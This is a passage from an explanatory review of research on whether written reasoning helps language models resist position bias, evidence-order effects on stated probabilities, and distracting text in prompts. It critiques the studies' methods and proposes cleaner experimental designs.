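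Li and colleagues also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without it. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it did not cite the most relevant one. These examples suggest how reasoning helps, but they don't show that it reduces position bias. Each question got one point for each of the five positions at which the model answered correctly, so a question that went from zero points to five counts as an improvement even though position made no difference in either mode. The analysis also leaves out the questions on which reasoning made the answer worse.

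#### Order effects on stated beliefs

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability instead of an answer. They gave the models a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene, along with up to 16 results from related experiments, and asked how likely the hypothesis was to be true. The order of the results should not affect the probability.

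To measure how far a result moves a belief from probability $p$ to $p'$, the team used decibans:

$$w = 10 \log_{10} \frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)}$$

In tests of Qwen3-30B, written reasoning reduced the extra weight of early evidence by about 0.5 decibans, both before and after the model was trained to state accurate probabilities. A shift of that size would move a belief of 50% to about 53%. Each comparison used the same model with reasoning on and off, so the direction of the effect is more convincing here than in a comparison of different models. The direction agrees with the result of Li and colleagues, but the reduction is modest, and the prompts contained a short list of results rather than long documents.

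The training had larger effects on some other inconsistencies. When Igoe and colleagues showed the untrained model a supporting result and a refuting one together, without letting it reason, the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7.54 decibans. After training, the difference was below 1 deciban, with or without reasoning.

Better predictions didn't guarantee less order bias. Of the three trained versions, the one that produced only a number made the most accurate forecasts but also gave the most extra weight to early evidence. That extra weight was 1.01 decibans, enough to move a belief from 50% to about 56%.

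### Reasoning when the prompt contains noise

*Lost in the Noise* seems to show the opposite of these results. It sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the distractor was to the question. As the similarity rose, the reasoning models wrote more reasoning tokens and got fewer answers right. The paper calls this an inverse scaling trend, in which more computation leads to worse performance.

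The extra reasoning was probably not a reaction to longer input, because longer distractors didn't lead to longer output. But the experiment didn't fix how much the models wrote, and a harder prompt can cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. In an invented example, a model writes 2,000 tokens and answers 80% of questions correctly when the distractors are easy to dismiss. When the distractors resemble the answer, it writes 4,000 tokens and answers 50% correctly, but would have answered only 40% correctly if it had stopped at 2,000. A chart of these results would show accuracy falling as reasoning grows, even though the extra reasoning raised accuracy on the harder prompts by 10 points.

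The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. The team used reinforcement learning to train several models on noisy prompts, either rewarding only correct answers or also rewarding the models for identifying helpful information in their reasoning. With hard distractors, the simple average of Qwen3-4B's eleven scores rose from 34.4 to 40.8 with the first reward and to 42.9 with both. Qwen3-30B's average rose from 50.3 to 50.8 with the first reward and to 52.7 with both. The second reward thus added only about 2 points for each model. It also reduced the share of reasoning chains that followed a distractor, as one would expect if distraction during reasoning causes some of the errors.

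With tools such as a search program and a calculator, reasoning models did better on clean prompts than they did without them, but worse on noisy ones. The paper suggests that models carry a false conclusion drawn from a distractor into later steps, and may then search for more material based on it. The high misleading rates of the search agents would fit this explanation, although those agents couldn't search during the test and gave short answers without explaining them.

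#### Can all of these results be right?

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different tasks. Li and colleagues moved a gold document among random ones, while *Lost in the Noise* changed how closely the other text resembled an answer. A model could have no position bias and still be easy to distract, for example if it scored 80% at every position with random documents and 50% at every position with hard distractors.

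Selection also plays a part. *Lost in the Noise* tested only reasoning models in its main experiment, so its results can't show whether the same models would have done better or worse without reasoning. To find out, a tester needs four scores for each model, with reasoning on and off and with clean and noisy prompts. The benefit of reasoning against noise in particular is then

$$(A_{\text{on, noisy}} - A_{\text{off, noisy}}) - (A_{\text{on, clean}} - A_{\text{off, clean}})$$

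where $A$ is accuracy. The second bracket removes the general benefit of reasoning, which a model would also have with isolated evidence. A positive result would mean that reasoning protects against noise, and a negative one that it makes noise more harmful.

Chroma's test on chat histories comes closest to this design. Reasoning mode noticeably raised scores on both the short and the long prompts, but a gap between the two remained even for the latest models tested. Since scores also rose on the short prompts, some of the benefit didn't come from finding evidence. In Claude Opus 4, for example, reasoning moved questions about dates and durations from the worst-answered type to the second best. These questions require a calculation even when the prompt contains only the relevant messages. Chroma gives these results only in charts, without the numbers needed to calculate whether the gap shrank.

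To find out whether long reasoning itself causes errors, a tester would have to set the length of the reasoning instead of letting the model choose it. The tester could run the same noisy question several times, randomly assigning each run a small, medium or large reasoning budget. If accuracy fell as the budget grew, the difficulty of the prompt could not be the reason, because the question and distractors would be the same.

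### How far the comparisons reach

No single kind of test covers all the newest models in these studies. Zhou and colleagues cover GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, but they test planted answers in short passages. Li and colleagues measure accuracy by position for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, but include no Claude or Gemini model. Chroma's needle test includes larger Claude and Gemini models from 2025 and found no notable effect of position, but a needle that is easy to find could hide one.

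Igoe and colleagues tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with a high reasoning setting. Both tended to rate true hypotheses as more likely than false ones, and the two models performed similarly. But their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time, and both changed their beliefs by more than the evidence justified. So even strong models using a high reasoning setting can recognize which hypothesis the evidence supports but misjudge how strongly it does.

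Each of these studies also used different prompts, question sets and scoring rules, so a position gap from one can't be combined with a misleading rate from another to rank developers. A fair ranking would require testing several developers' flagship models on the same questions, with the same distractors and positions, and with reasoning both on and off.
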